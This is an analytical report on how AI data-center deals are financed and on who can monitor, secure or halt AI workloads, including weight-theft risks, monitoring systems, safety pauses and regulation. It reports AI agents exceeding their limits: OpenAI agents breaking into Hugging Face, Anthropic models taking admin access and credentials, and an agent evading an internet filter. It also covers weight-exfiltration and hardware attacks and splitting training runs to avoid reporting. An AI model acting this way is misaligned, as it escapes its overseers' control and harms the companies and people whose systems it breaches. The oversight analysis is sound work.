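Investors often care a lot about information rights, such as regular accounts, advance budgets and notice of large contracts, which let them object before a decision is final. These rights can also reveal a competitor's plans, which is awkward when the investor supplies or competes with several AI developers. Microsoft, for example, had a non-voting observer seat on OpenAI's board until it gave it up in July 2024. OpenAI confidentially filed for a stock market listing in mid-2026, according to *OpenAI IPO filing exposes US$665bn spending web and Altman conflict risks* (Chang, 2026). A public prospectus would have to describe any important rights that large shareholders keep, as well as OpenAI's dealings with companies in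 which Sam Altman has invested.

### Shares for the customer

AMD used shares to win OpenAI as a customer. In October 2025 it gave OpenAI a warrant to buy up to 160 million AMD shares at one cent each, and OpenAI agreed to deploy six gigawatts of AMD's chips. OpenAI receives the first batch when it deploys the first gigawatt, and the rest as its purchases grow to six gigawatts. AMD's share price also has to reach certain levels, up to $600 for the last batch, and OpenAI has to meet technical and commercial milestones.

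At $600 a share, the full warrant would be worth $96 billion, or $16 billion for each gigawatt of chips. The $16 billion is more than half of Epoch AI's estimate of the cost of a gigawatt of servers and networks. This discount would leave AMD's other shareholders with a smaller part of the company, though they would also have gained from the higher share price.

The warrant gives OpenAI a financial reason to choose AMD's chips but leaves it free to buy from competitors. Suppose OpenAI had installed five gigawatts of AMD's chips and was choosing a supplier for a sixth. If AMD had divided the shares equally among the gigawatts and its share price had reached $600, a competitor's offer would have to be $16 billion better than AMD's to win the order. In Ohio, by contrast, OpenAI has agreed not to use competing chips, apart from the exceptions. OpenAI could also keep the AMD shares and vote with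 them. It would then own roughly a tenth of AMD, which is more than it expects to own of SB Energy.

Nvidia has taken warrants as well as cash for its help. Smaller cloud firms gave it warrants in return for lease guarantees, according to State of AI. The first of these guarantees had a limit of $860 million, and in early 2026 the maximum for all of them together was $3.5 billion, a thirtieth of the figure for the Ohio guarantee. It is not clear whether Nvidia received anything for the Ohio guarantee beyond the exclusive supply of chips.

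Nvidia's earlier plan for OpenAI was closer to a direct purchase of influence. In a letter of intent in September 2025, the two companies described a project of at least 10 gigawatts, with Nvidia investing up to $100 billion in OpenAI. The plan stalled after some people inside Nvidia expressed doubts, according to The Next Web's *Nvidia halved its $250bn promise to OpenAI*. A letter of intent does not normally bind the parties to go ahead, so Nvidia could let the plan lapse. SiliconANGLE notes that Nvidia has still become a major investor in OpenAI.

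The two plans expose Nvidia to different risks. Under the 2025 plan, Nvidia would have paid up to $10 billion in cash per gigawatt and received OpenAI shares in return. The Ohio guarantee could cost it $25 billion per gigawatt, but may cost nothing.

Nvidia's shareholders objected to the size of the guarantee. In July 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that Nvidia was considering guaranteeing about $250 billion for the whole Ohio campus, and Nvidia's shares fell 5%. Fortune (2026) reports that the figure then dropped to "less than $120 billion" before the companies settled on $105 billion. State of AI, citing the Journal, attributes the reduction to investors' concerns about the risk. However, roughly four-fifths of the reduction came from covering fewer buildings, and the rest from guaranteeing less per gigawatt. The final guarantee covers 4.25 of the campus's 8 gigawatts, which would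 have been about $133 billion at the original rate.

### Lenders' covenants and step-in rights

Lenders begin to influence a data center before anyone signs the lease. Clifford Chance advises its clients to draft the lease "backward from the target rating", so that it suits the eventual bondholders as well as the bank that pays for construction. An AI developer might want the right to leave after repeated outages, but bondholders want rent that continues until the bonds mature. If the site owner needs a high bond rating, the developer may have to give up that right or pay a large fee to use it.

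Lenders insist on a strong tenant or guarantor partly because they know little about the assets. According to SemiAnalysis, an AI and chip research firm, most banks still have only a basic understanding of the AI compute market, and good price records for rented GPUs are scarce. A bank that can't estimate what a used cluster would earn prefers to rely on the credit of a company it knows. Guarantors like Nvidia therefore have more influence now than they would in a mature market, where lenders could judge the assets.

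Covenants give lenders influence after the loan begins. These are the borrower's promises, for example, to keep the property insured, or not to borrow more, sell the site or change an important contract without the lenders' consent. If an OpenAI request for denser racks changed the rent or the length of the lease, it could therefore need approval from both the site owner and the owner's lenders.

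Another common covenant compares the borrower's income with its debt payments. SB Energy's Cosmos campus in Austin shows how this might work. An SB Energy subsidiary raised $999 million for the campus by selling senior secured notes, which give their holders a claim on the assets ahead of other creditors, according to Milbank (2026), the law firm that advised SB Energy. The rent averages about $167 million a year. If SB Energy paid 8% interest and repaid the debt in equal yearly installments over the 15-year lease, its payments would be about $117 million a year. Suppose a covenant let SB Energy take profit out of the project only if income after running costs was at least 1.25 times the debt payments, or $146 million. SB Energy could then take out no profit in any year when running costs exceeded $21 million, even if it had paid every installment on time. The interest rate, repayment schedule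 and ratio are invented, but lenders to single projects often impose limits of this kind.

If the borrower defaults, lenders want to keep the rent coming in. The law firm Bryan Cave Leighton Paisner (2026) expects cure rights, step-in rights and assignment to be central to AI infrastructure loans. Cure rights let lenders fix the borrower's default themselves, usually by paying its bills. Step-in rights let them temporarily take over the borrower's role or appoint someone else to do so. Assignment lets them transfer the contracts to a new owner. To make these rights work, lenders sign direct agreements with the tenant and the main contractors, who promise to warn the lenders of a default and to accept a replacement for the borrower.

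The lenders at Abilene have not published their loan agreements. Under the usual terms, if the venture of Crusoe, Blue Owl and Primary missed a debt payment, its lenders could pay any overdue bills and then bring in another company to run the buildings. As a last resort, they could seize the campus and sell it. Oracle would keep paying rent, but to whomever the lenders named. OpenAI would probably continue its training runs throughout, but it might have no say in who became Oracle's landlord. If Oracle defaulted, the lenders would have buildings with no tenant, so they would have good reason to deal directly with OpenAI.

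Lenders have almost no interest in what the computers are used for, as long as someone pays. They can still affect security by replacing an operator. Bryan Cave Leighton Paisner notes that replacing an operator in practice also requires access to software and data. If the lenders financed the chips as well as the building, the new operator might need administrator access to machines that hold an AI developer's model weights. The developer would want the right to approve the new operator, or at least enough notice to move the weights first.

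The Ohio campus is more complicated because Nvidia has its own remedies. If OpenAI defaulted, the lenders might prefer a quick sale, but Nvidia might choose to wait for a year. The lenders could probably accept the delay if the costs Nvidia covered in the meantime included the interest on their loans.

Nvidia's guarantee starts only when a building is finished and its lease begins, so construction lenders need other protection. People familiar with the plan told Reuters that SB Energy would first raise equity, possibly from its stock market listing and from SoftBank, and then add project loans and perhaps bonds. A late listing could delay the loans or leave SoftBank to provide more of the money.

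### The dispute over circular deals

Critics call many of these deals circular. In a simple case, a chip maker invests $10 billion in an AI developer, and the developer spends the money on the chip maker's products. The chip maker reports $10 billion of sales, although no outside customer has paid for anything. Investors might then overestimate the demand for chips and fund too many data centers.

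Nvidia denies the charge in its explanation of the Ohio deal: "No. OpenAI will pay the lease." Mint quotes SB Energy's co-chief executive, Rich Hossfeld, as saying that Nvidia's participation "helps us to unlock things like investment-grade financing". According to TechRepublic, OpenAI's warrants help align its interests with those of the company building its data centers.

Nvidia is right that the Ohio deal is not a simple case of a supplier giving a customer money to buy its chips. Nvidia pays OpenAI nothing there, and its $3 billion investment in SB Energy will help pay for sites and power, not for Nvidia's chips. The 2025 letter of intent is much closer to that case, since Nvidia would have given cash to the company that was buying its chips. AMD's warrant falls in between, because AMD gives OpenAI no cash, but OpenAI could sell the shares and use the proceeds to buy AMD's chips.

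Even in Ohio, some of the rent may come indirectly from Nvidia, which is an investor in OpenAI. According to The Next Web, OpenAI plans to pay the rent from growing revenue and the money it raises. Nobody can trace which of those dollars pay the rent, so it is more useful to ask whether OpenAI's customers will eventually pay enough to cover its costs. If they do, Nvidia will have provided ordinary early funding to a growing customer.

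A better argument against the Ohio deal is that one tenant's failure could cause Nvidia several losses at once. Universal Asset Owners points out that Nvidia's revenue depends partly on the tenant whose leases it guarantees, while the value of the buildings depends on demand for Nvidia's products. State of AI makes a similar point, that Nvidia would need a new tenant just after a leading AI developer had failed, when other developers might also be cutting back. Nobody has ever had to find a new tenant for an AI campus of several gigawatts. Nvidia could then owe $45 billion on a site that sold for $60 billion, lose a chip order worth $150 billion or more, and see its shares in SB Energy fall. Some of Nvidia's creditors seem worried too. According to The Next Web, such financing pushed the price of insurance against an Nvidia default to a record in July 2026.

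Nvidia can reply that its losses are capped, that the guarantee takes effect in stages from 2028 to 2030, and that its chips suit many customers. These protections are reasonable if only OpenAI fails, but they would help much less if demand for AI fell generally.

The deals align the incentives of the companies that sign them, but they can also give OpenAI conflicting incentives. OpenAI earns AMD shares by installing AMD's chips, but it has promised to fill half of the Ohio campus with Nvidia's. Its SB Energy warrants also give it less reason to negotiate a lower rent. Even if OpenAI's managers handle these conflicts sensibly, an outside shareholder would struggle to tell whether they chose a supplier for its chips or for the shares that came with them.

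Some evidence supports the companies' claim to have unlocked construction. Investors accepted much lower interest on the portion of the debt for Anthropic's chips that Broadcom backed, and SB Energy could hardly have borrowed for a campus of this size against OpenAI's credit alone. But SB Energy has not started building the capacity it promised in Ohio, and by the end of September 2026 it had borrowed only a small fraction of what it plans to spend. Nvidia's backing has helped SB Energy sign a very large tenant. It will become clearer whether that backing also brings in loans at investment-grade rates as SB Energy borrows for the first Ohio building.

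Outsiders may still struggle to trace the financing because the obligations for one campus appear in several companies' accounts. SB Energy and its subsidiaries will record the loans, Nvidia disclosed the guarantee as a possible future payment, and OpenAI will record each lease only when it begins. At the end of March 2026, before it signed in Ohio, OpenAI reported no debt but had about $665 billion of purchase commitments that did not appear on its balance sheet, according to Dina (2026), in *OpenAI's light balance sheet faces a hard IPO look*.

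## Who can monitor, secure and stop the AI workloads

Lenders and guarantors mostly want to know whether somebody will keep paying for a data center, but safety oversight requires the power to see what the machines are running, keep thieves from copying the model weights, and stop a workload that turns out to be dangerous. The AI developer holds most of this power, even on machines it rents. Its partners can reach the equipment and switch it off, but they know little about what it is running and have few known rights to act on a safety concern.

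### What each partner can see and stop

The companies have withheld or redacted most of their contracts, so some of them may have rights that outsiders don't know about.

| Company | What it can technically do | What its contracts allow | What it knows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Site owner, such as SB Energy | Cut the power or cooling; enter the halls and reach the servers | Usually, end a lease over unpaid rent. No known right to monitor workloads or stop them on safety grounds | Power use, heat, who enters the building |
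| Cloud provider, such as CoreWeave or Oracle | Switch off machines, disconnect the network, change the servers' low-level software | CoreWeave may suspend OpenAI's service to obey a legal order, but not on its own suspicion. Oracle's contract with OpenAI is private | Faults, the share of capacity in use, the volume of network traffic |
| Chip supplier, such as Nvidia | Withhold new chips, repairs and software updates | No known right to monitor or stop OpenAI's workloads | Orders, faults, any operating data the customer shares |
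| AI developer, such as OpenAI | Start, pause or stop any run; withdraw a model; control the keys to its weights | Authority over its own workloads, within the law | Training data, code, the models' outputs and written reasoning |

SB Energy's staff could stop every machine in a building by opening a few circuit breakers, without knowing whether they had interrupted a training run, a safety test or a service that hospitals rely on. An engineer could perhaps distinguish a training run from a public service by reading the power meters, but could not tell from them what a model is learning. In a large training run, thousands of chips compute in step and then wait while they exchange results, so power use rises and falls in a regular pattern. A public service's power use follows its users' daily habits.

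Cutting the power at one site also has limited effect. AI developers save copies of an unfinished model at regular intervals, so a training run that loses power an hour after the last copy loses an hour of work and can resume at another site. A popular model usually runs at several sites at once, so requests would go to the others. The breakers are therefore useful in an emergency inside one building, but no single site owner can take a widely used model out of service.

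Nvidia has even less immediate power. It says its GPUs contain no kill switch, and cutting off updates or spare parts might not affect a customer for months.

A cloud provider is better placed to be a second observer, since it often runs the network and might notice strange outgoing traffic. A second observer could be useful because AI developers miss things. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents (models that carry out tasks with software tools) broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while taking a cybersecurity test. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) acknowledges that the company's monitoring had not covered every run in which models used tools.

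Anthropic had a similar failure in a test environment run by another company. According to The Indian Express's (2026) summary of Anthropic's prospectus, the environment allowed internet access by mistake, and four Anthropic models entered real companies' systems during exercises that lasted about 10 to 34 hours. One model gained administrator access, collected credentials and read someone's personal information. A cloud provider might have noticed the connections, but with only operating statistics, it would have struggled to tell an attack from an authorized test.

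OpenAI has since built a faster system. Small detectors inspect the model's internal activity at every step and pass anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes. For the most serious alerts, its safety, security and research teams have another 30 minutes to establish that they are false alarms. If the teams can't, they are expected to pause the activity. The monitoring uses roughly 20% as much compute as the work being monitored, and on rented machines OpenAI has to pay for that extra capacity.

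An AI developer can also lose money by monitoring its customers closely. Anthropic estimates that 5% to 7% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026, or roughly $2 billion, came from customers it later found to be breaking its rules. It keeps earning from such customers while it investigates them. Its cloud suppliers have little reason to press it to monitor more closely, since most of them get their minimum payments anyway.

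### Who decides inside OpenAI

OpenAI set its own rules for dangerous models in its Preparedness Framework, which has High and Critical thresholds for abilities that could lead to severe harm. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), a model reaches the Critical threshold for cybersecurity if it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them, without a person guiding each step. Astra was the first model OpenAI placed at this level.

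Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, and the chief executive or someone he appoints makes the final decision. The board's Safety and Security Committee can review that decision, and the board can reverse it. If a model reaches the Critical level, OpenAI is supposed to halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards.

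The committee became stronger when OpenAI restructured in October 2025. It now belongs to the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the company. The committee's chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, does not sit on the for-profit company's board. Under terms OpenAI agreed with Delaware's attorney general, the committee can demand safeguards and halt a model's release even if the framework would allow the release. The terms are less explicit about whether it can stop a training run.

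The Foundation also appoints and can remove the for-profit company's directors. It held only about 26% of the shares after the restructuring, slightly less than Microsoft, so its control comes from special voting rights. OpenAI's large investors, including SoftBank and Nvidia, therefore can't replace the directors if they dislike a pause, though they could refuse to invest more.

These rules apply to OpenAI's models wherever they run. If OpenAI trains a model in Abilene, its managers have to follow the framework, and the committee can question them about it. But the rules do not bind Oracle, which runs the machines. The committee cannot order Oracle to keep a technician out of a hall or change the software on its network switches. Oracle would have to agree to such measures by contract, for instance in a security appendix like the unpublished one in OpenAI's agreement with CoreWeave.

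Some suppliers have their own safety policies. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, lists twelve companies that have published one, including Microsoft, Amazon, Nvidia and xAI. Oracle, CoreWeave and SB Energy are not on the list. According to METR, these policies describe how the companies will evaluate their own models. They are therefore of little help when the model belongs to a customer.

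### The pauses of August and September 2026

In the months after the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI first stopped models in its research clusters from running code or using tools that could reach the internet. It soon allowed limited code execution again, then reviewed the workloads one at a time. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and receives rewards for good results.

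OpenAI announced on August 7, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level. It kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold until August 28 and some smaller experimental runs on hold for longer. In mid-August, OpenAI had yet to move many other Astra workloads to more secure environments and was giving priority to safety research.

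OpenAI paused again in late September, about four weeks after the large run restarted, this time halting training, testing and tool use by its most capable models. The Associated Press linked the pause to incidents in which OpenAI's agents had probed US government websites. Press Trust of India, citing OpenAI's account, instead attributed it to an agent in a training run that had got around an internet filter on September 20 and put questions to an outside chatbot. OpenAI said it would resume only once it was confident in additional safeguards.

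*Pacing model development* and *Path to Astra* do not name the person or committee that ordered the August pause. On-call teams are expected to act on a single suspicious run themselves. If OpenAI followed its framework, Sam Altman or someone he appointed would normally decide whether to halt many projects at once. The committee may have pressed for the August pause or only heard about it afterwards.

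A White House official said that OpenAI had voluntarily informed the administration of its plan to delay Astra's release, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). OpenAI's two posts don't mention any compute partner. A veto by such a partner is very unlikely, because a landlord or cloud provider normally has no say in whether a paying customer uses its machines.

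Some partners probably noticed the pause anyway. CoreWeave may track how much of its capacity is in use, and a site owner can see power use fall. OpenAI would also have had a reason to warn whoever runs the power supply, since a sudden drop of hundreds of megawatts can disturb the local grid.

Partners may have had more influence over the restart than over the decision to stop. OpenAI required stricter separation between workloads, tighter network controls and fewer standing access privileges before work could resume. At a site where Oracle runs the network, OpenAI might have needed Oracle's engineers to make some of these changes. In that case, OpenAI could have stopped the run by itself but would have had to wait for Oracle before restarting it.

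### Do fixed payments discourage pauses?

Critics can argue that take-or-pay contracts make safety pauses less likely. During a pause, a developer with a fixed bill would keep paying for computing it wasn't using, whereas one that pays only for what it uses would save money.

OpenAI wrote that its new security standards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research", but gave no amount. It almost certainly paid for any idle machines itself. The prices in CoreWeave's contract are secret and could include a discount for safety pauses, but a provider with loans to repay would have little reason to offer one.

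If the August pause idled 200 megawatts for two weeks, the unused capacity would have cost roughly $100 million, or 0.2% of the $50 billion that OpenAI expected to spend on compute in 2026. This assumes a price of $13 billion per gigawatt a year, about what OpenAI will pay Oracle. The true figure may have been much lower, because OpenAI could use the machines for smaller runs, safety research or paying users.

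The contracts did not prevent the pauses. Anthropic, which owes Google, Amazon and Microsoft large minimum payments, also delayed the initial training of an advanced model by more than a month to better protect it from theft. It suspended some cybersecurity tests and riskier training exercises too.

Despite these cases, fixed payments may still discourage companies from stopping. OpenAI might have paused for longer if stopping had saved it money. Both companies also paused mainly research and training, and kept selling the models they had already released. Withdrawing a successful model would be much harder. About 80% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 came from customers who pay by usage, and their payments for a withdrawn model would stop immediately while most of the compute bill continued. If a withdrawal cost Anthropic half its revenue, it would lose about $2.8 billion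 a month and still owe an average of $5.9 billion a month for compute.

Anthropic has enough cash to keep making its fixed payments through several months of lost sales. A developer that relied on each month's sales to pay its cloud provider might not, and its managers would have a strong reason to decide that a worrying test result was a false alarm. Fixed payments are therefore most dangerous when the developer has little cash in reserve.

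Competition may well discourage pauses more than the contracts do. Axios notes that Anthropic once promised to pause training if its models became too powerful for it to control, but weakened the promise in February 2026. Anthropic argued that if one developer stopped alone, less careful ones could pull ahead. That argument would apply just as much if Anthropic owned all its data centers.

### Model weights on other companies' machines

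Pausing a workload does not protect model weights that someone has already copied. An AI developer can encrypt the weights in storage and in transit over a network, but the chips have to decrypt them to run the model. At that point, the people who maintain the machines might be able to copy them.

A technician with physical access could remove a drive or attach a device to a server, and someone with administrative access could do damage remotely. Even on a "bare metal" service, where OpenAI installs its own operating system, the provider usually maintains the low-level software beneath it. Someone who tampered with that software might be able to read the server's memory.

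The strongest technical protection is encryption in use, which the industry calls confidential computing. Before the weights arrive, the processors send the AI developer a signed report on the software they are running. If the report is as expected, the developer releases the decryption key, and the weights become readable only inside the protected hardware. The cloud provider's administrators can keep the machine running without seeing the weights. The developer still has to trust the chip makers, whose hardware signs the report.

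Confidential computing protects a workload better against administrators than against someone with physical access to the server. In October 2025, researchers demonstrated an attack called TEE.fail. They connected a device costing less than $1,000 to a server's memory and extracted secret keys from Intel and AMD processors. They could then forge the signed reports used to verify this protection, including those for Nvidia's GPUs. Intel and AMD consider such physical attacks outside the scope of their protection, so locks, cameras and staff checks at the site remain important.

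AI developers also limit how fast data can leave the site. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up a terabyte. A thief could send it out in about 13 minutes over a 10-gigabit-per-second connection, but would need about 22 hours if the site capped outgoing traffic at 100 megabits per second. The cap gives the security team time to notice the theft, but it doesn't stop someone from carrying out a drive.

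Audits mostly check procedures, such as whether the provider logs visitors and removes the accounts of former employees. They rarely establish whether a skilled insider could copy a model's weights. OpenAI's contract with CoreWeave lets it test the defenses at CoreWeave's sites by trying to break in. It is unclear whether OpenAI has the same right at Oracle's sites.

### The dispute over Anthropic's cloud providers

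In a November 2025 post, *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments*, Oliver Habryka, who runs the discussion site LessWrong, accused Anthropic of breaking the security promises in its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP). The policy required a set of protections known as ASL-3, which Anthropic first applied to Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains that one aim of these protections is to keep outsiders from obtaining the model's weights.

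Under the policy, Anthropic should be highly protected against attackers including "corporate espionage teams". Anthropic runs its models in data centers that belong to Google, Amazon and Microsoft. Habryka argued that if a senior executive at one of these companies approved a theft, its staff would have almost unlimited physical access to machines holding the weights. Habryka concluded that Anthropic probably could not withstand such an attack and was therefore in breach of the policy.

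Jason Clinton, who works on security at Anthropic, replied that the company applied the ASL-3 protections in its cloud environments without exception. Habryka asked whether this meant that no provider could extract the weights even with its executives' support. Clinton pointed to Anthropic's May 14, 2025 change, which removed "sophisticated insiders", meaning those who have or can request access to systems that process model weights, from the threats that ASL-3 had to cover.

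The argument then depended on who counts as an insider. Habryka thought the word meant Anthropic's own staff. Holden Karnofsky, who works on the policy at Anthropic, thought it could naturally include people at a supplier who have authorized access, and cited a US government definition. Habryka estimated that this reading would exclude 2,000 to 3,000 people from the threats the policy protects against, instead of the 50 to 100 that he and others had assumed. Karnofsky doubted that thousands of people at Anthropic's partners had authorized access to the weights. Habryka answered that the policy refers to access to the systems, and that a data center's managers clearly have that access.

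Habryka has the better case on the policy's wording. The policy lists corporate espionage teams and makes no exception for a supplier's teams. Karnofsky admitted he was not sure why it defined sophisticated insiders as it did, and promised to push for a clearer version.

Karnofsky is more convincing about the danger. He argued that the main concern at that level of capability was terrorists acting alone or in small groups, and he doubted that executives at these companies would approve a theft. Another critic pointed out that a theft would be a serious crime and could do lasting damage to a company like Microsoft. Habryka agreed that it was unlikely, estimating about a 6% chance that any of the three would think an attempt worth the risk within a year. He cited Volkswagen's emissions fraud as proof that large companies sometimes take such risks.

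Whichever reading is right, Karnofsky's reply shows that he did not think the policy required Anthropic to keep its weights safe from its cloud providers' executives. This matters more since the dispute, because Anthropic now also rents from SpaceX. According to SpaceX's prospectus, which Willison quotes, Grok 5 is training at Colossus II, where Anthropic also rents capacity, so a direct competitor may employ the technicians who maintain Anthropic's machines. Anthropic also plans to use dedicated data centers, which other companies will run on its behalf, according to IBTimes UK. Those companies' staff will still have physical access, but they will be less likely to work for a competitor.

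### SpaceX's claim that it could take back its machines

SpaceX has also claimed the right to stop Anthropic's work. When the companies announced their deal in May 2026, Elon Musk wrote on X that SpaceX could take its machines back if Claude did things that "harm humanity". *Elon Musk called Anthropic ‘evil’ 3 months ago* (Roytburg, 2026) notes that the press release did not mention this right and that it may not be in the contract.

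Musk's statement is so far the only evidence of a safety clause, and later filings have not confirmed it. *Anthropic and SpaceX* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) compares the terms that the two companies disclosed, and the only way out it describes is the 90-day notice. SpaceX told the Securities and Exchange Commission that it did not have to file the contracts themselves, so they could still contain a safety clause.

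Without a safety clause, SpaceX has less freedom to leave than it had under the June terms, which let either company give notice from about August 2026. Both must now wait until early 2027. After that, SpaceX can leave without giving a reason, so a safety clause would mainly matter in an emergency that could not wait 90 days. Musk has promised Anthropic "a reasonable off-ramp" if SpaceX needs the machines back, according to The Next Web's *Musk walks back the Anthropic Colossus deal to a six-month lease*.

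One argument for letting a supplier stop a dangerous workload is that Anthropic's managers might hesitate to shut down a model that earns billions, or might not believe that it was dangerous. A supplier can act within minutes and doesn't depend on that model's success. Even a supplier that competes with Anthropic might sometimes be right about the danger.

But SpaceX would gain too much from stopping Claude on a false suspicion. Doing so could hurt a competitor and let SpaceX train Grok on the same machines. SpaceX told the Commission that it could easily give Anthropic's capacity to other customers or use it for its own models. Under a contract like CoreWeave's, it would also know so little about Anthropic's workloads that it might have to rely on news reports to decide whether Claude was causing harm.

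Musk's wording makes this worse, because "harm humanity" could mean almost anything. In February he called Claude "misanthropic and evil" over its supposed bias against certain groups, but by May he had met Anthropic's staff and was satisfied with their work. Investor Gene Munster told Roytburg that the provision mattered less than "who's running the provision".

A competing supplier should therefore not make this decision alone, though it could carry out someone else's decision. The contract could define the emergency narrowly, name an independent judge, and bar the supplier from using or renting out the machines until the judge rules. If Anthropic owed nothing during that time, SpaceX would lose about $100 million a day at the full fee. That loss should deter SpaceX from acting on a pretext, but it would also deter it from acting on a real danger, which is another reason to give the decision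 to someone with no money at stake.

The judge would need to know what the models were doing. Anthropic has given six METR employees access to its internal tools and systems, according to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Mocks Anthropic With Chilling AI Warning*. These employees probably know far more about Claude than SpaceX's technicians do, and METR has no competing model to sell. But they can evaluate Anthropic's systems only because Anthropic allows it, and some confidential information can be redacted.

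## What governments can require of each partner

A government can impose oversight duties on any company in a compute consortium, whether or not the AI developer consents. So far, lawmakers have placed almost all AI-specific duties on the developer. The other partners are mostly subject to older kinds of law, such as export controls on chips, security rules for cloud services and environmental permits for buildings.

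### AI statutes and the companies they bind

The European Union's AI Act has applied since August 2025 to general-purpose AI models, which can perform many different tasks. The duties for these models fall on the "provider", which the Act defines as whoever develops a model, or has one developed, and places it on the market under its own name or trademark. OpenAI is the provider of its models wherever it trains them. Oracle and SB Energy neither develop these models nor put their names on them, so they aren't providers. Buying shares in OpenAI doesn't make an investor a provider.

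The EU AI Act requires providers of general-purpose AI models to document each model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. It presumes that a model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Providers of models that pose a systemic risk must also test them, reduce their risks, report serious incidents, and protect the models and their "physical infrastructure" against cyberattacks.

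The duty to protect infrastructure extends to buildings the provider doesn't own. At Abilene, OpenAI can ensure adequate protection only by getting the right terms from Oracle, which has to get some of them from its landlord. If the protection is inadequate, the European Commission can fine OpenAI, but not Oracle, under these rules. The fine can be up to 3% of OpenAI's worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher.

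Since August 2026 the Commission has also been able to demand documents from a model's provider, evaluate the model, and order the provider to withdraw it from the European market. The Act does not give the Commission the power to make a cloud provider switch off a customer's machines.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, binds "frontier developers", companies that have trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ operations. The heaviest duties apply only to those with more than $500 million in annual revenue, including affiliates' revenue. These larger developers must publish a safety framework that explains how they protect unreleased model weights from "internal or external parties". All frontier developers must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger.

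New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. It follows California's approach but gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident. Illinois's SB 315 is also aimed at AI developers.

Under the California definition, a site owner or cloud provider that rents out the machines has not trained the model, so it has no duties for that model. An affiliate's revenue can put a developer over the $500 million threshold, but the affiliate does not take on the developer's duties. Google, Microsoft and SpaceX have duties for any frontier models they train themselves, but not for Claude when it runs on their machines.

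These definitions leave a gap when something goes wrong at a partner's site. If a cloud provider's technician copied a model's weights and sold them, California would count the theft as a critical safety incident only if it led to death or injury. Until then, the developer would not have to report it on that ground, and the cloud provider would not have to report it at all. The law's whistleblower protections cover employees of the developer who work on these risks, so a technician at Oracle who noticed the theft would have to rely on more general laws for protection.

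An earlier California bill, SB 1047, would have closed part of this gap. It would have required anyone running a large computing cluster to identify customers who bought enough compute to train a covered model, and to be able to shut down everything those customers were running. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024, and SB 53 has no equivalent requirements.

Governments could reasonably bind only the developer. It knows far more about the model than its partners do, and if several companies shared the duty, each could blame the others for a failure. This approach depends on whether the developer can get what it needs from its partners by contract. OpenAI can probably do that with CoreWeave, whose contract already lets it test the site's defenses. A smaller developer on standard terms might be legally responsible for security it has no right to inspect.

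### The White House accord

The US federal government has relied on voluntary promises. On September 29, 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an accord with President Trump. The accord calls for internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee at the companies, according to the Associated Press and Forbes. No court can enforce it, though Trump called it "morally binding".

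Of the companies named in Stargate's founding statement, only OpenAI and Nvidia are among the six signatories. SoftBank, Oracle, MGX, Microsoft and Arm are not, and neither are SB Energy and CoreWeave, which the statement does not name. Each signatory promises to supervise itself, so signing does not give Nvidia a right to audit OpenAI.

The accord could still affect a site owner or cloud provider. If an outside auditor of OpenAI asked how Oracle controls access to the servers, OpenAI would have a reason to negotiate for an answer, but Oracle could refuse without breaking any promise of its own.

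### Regulating through the cloud provider

*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) proposes giving cloud providers legal duties of their own. It compares these to banks' duties to check their customers and report suspicious payments, and airlines' duty to verify passengers' identities. A regulator can't watch every AI developer closely, but a few cloud providers host many of them and already measure how much compute each one uses.

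The proposal has four roles. OpenAI's contract with CoreWeave gives some idea of how each would fit an existing deal:

| Role | What the provider would do | Feasibility in 2024, according to Heim and colleagues | What CoreWeave's contract with OpenAI allows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secure | Protect the buildings, network and low-level software | Good enough against opportunistic thieves, but not against determined experts | OpenAI may test CoreWeave's defenses |
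| Keep records | Store data on who used how much compute | Highly feasible | CoreWeave may collect operating statistics |
| Verify | Check a customer's identity and whether its workload matches its declaration | Likely for identity, type of workload and amount of compute, but not for training data or test results | CoreWeave may look at OpenAI's data only if the law requires it |
| Enforce | Cut off customers that break the rules | Highly feasible for a whole account, but not for a single model | CoreWeave may suspend service to obey a binding order |

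A statute that let a regulator order CoreWeave to check or stop a workload would therefore fit this contract fairly well, but no such statute exists.

A provider could verify the amount of compute without reading any code, because it needs only the number of chips, their speed, how busy they were and for how long. Suppose an AI developer rents 100,000 chips that each perform 10¹⁵ useful operations per second. Together they perform 10²⁰ operations per second, so they reach California's threshold of 10²⁶ operations after a million seconds, or about 11.6 days.

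It would then have to establish that the chips were training one large model rather than several small ones, which might not require a report. Heim and colleagues suggest that the developer declare how it is using the chips and the provider check whether the machines' activity matches. They think this would probably work for inference and for large-scale pre-training, the first and longest stage of training, in which a model learns from a huge body of data. Reinforcement learning may be harder to classify because the model alternates between producing answers and learning from them. OpenAI's pauses in 2026 involved reinforcement learning, so a monitoring scheme that could not detect it would miss some of the runs that most concern regulators.

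A developer could also split its work between providers. If two providers each hosted half of a training run of 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations, each would host only 6 × 10²⁵ and neither would have to report anything. Heim and colleagues want providers to report in a common format so that a regulator can add up the figures. This would matter a great deal for Anthropic, which has many suppliers.

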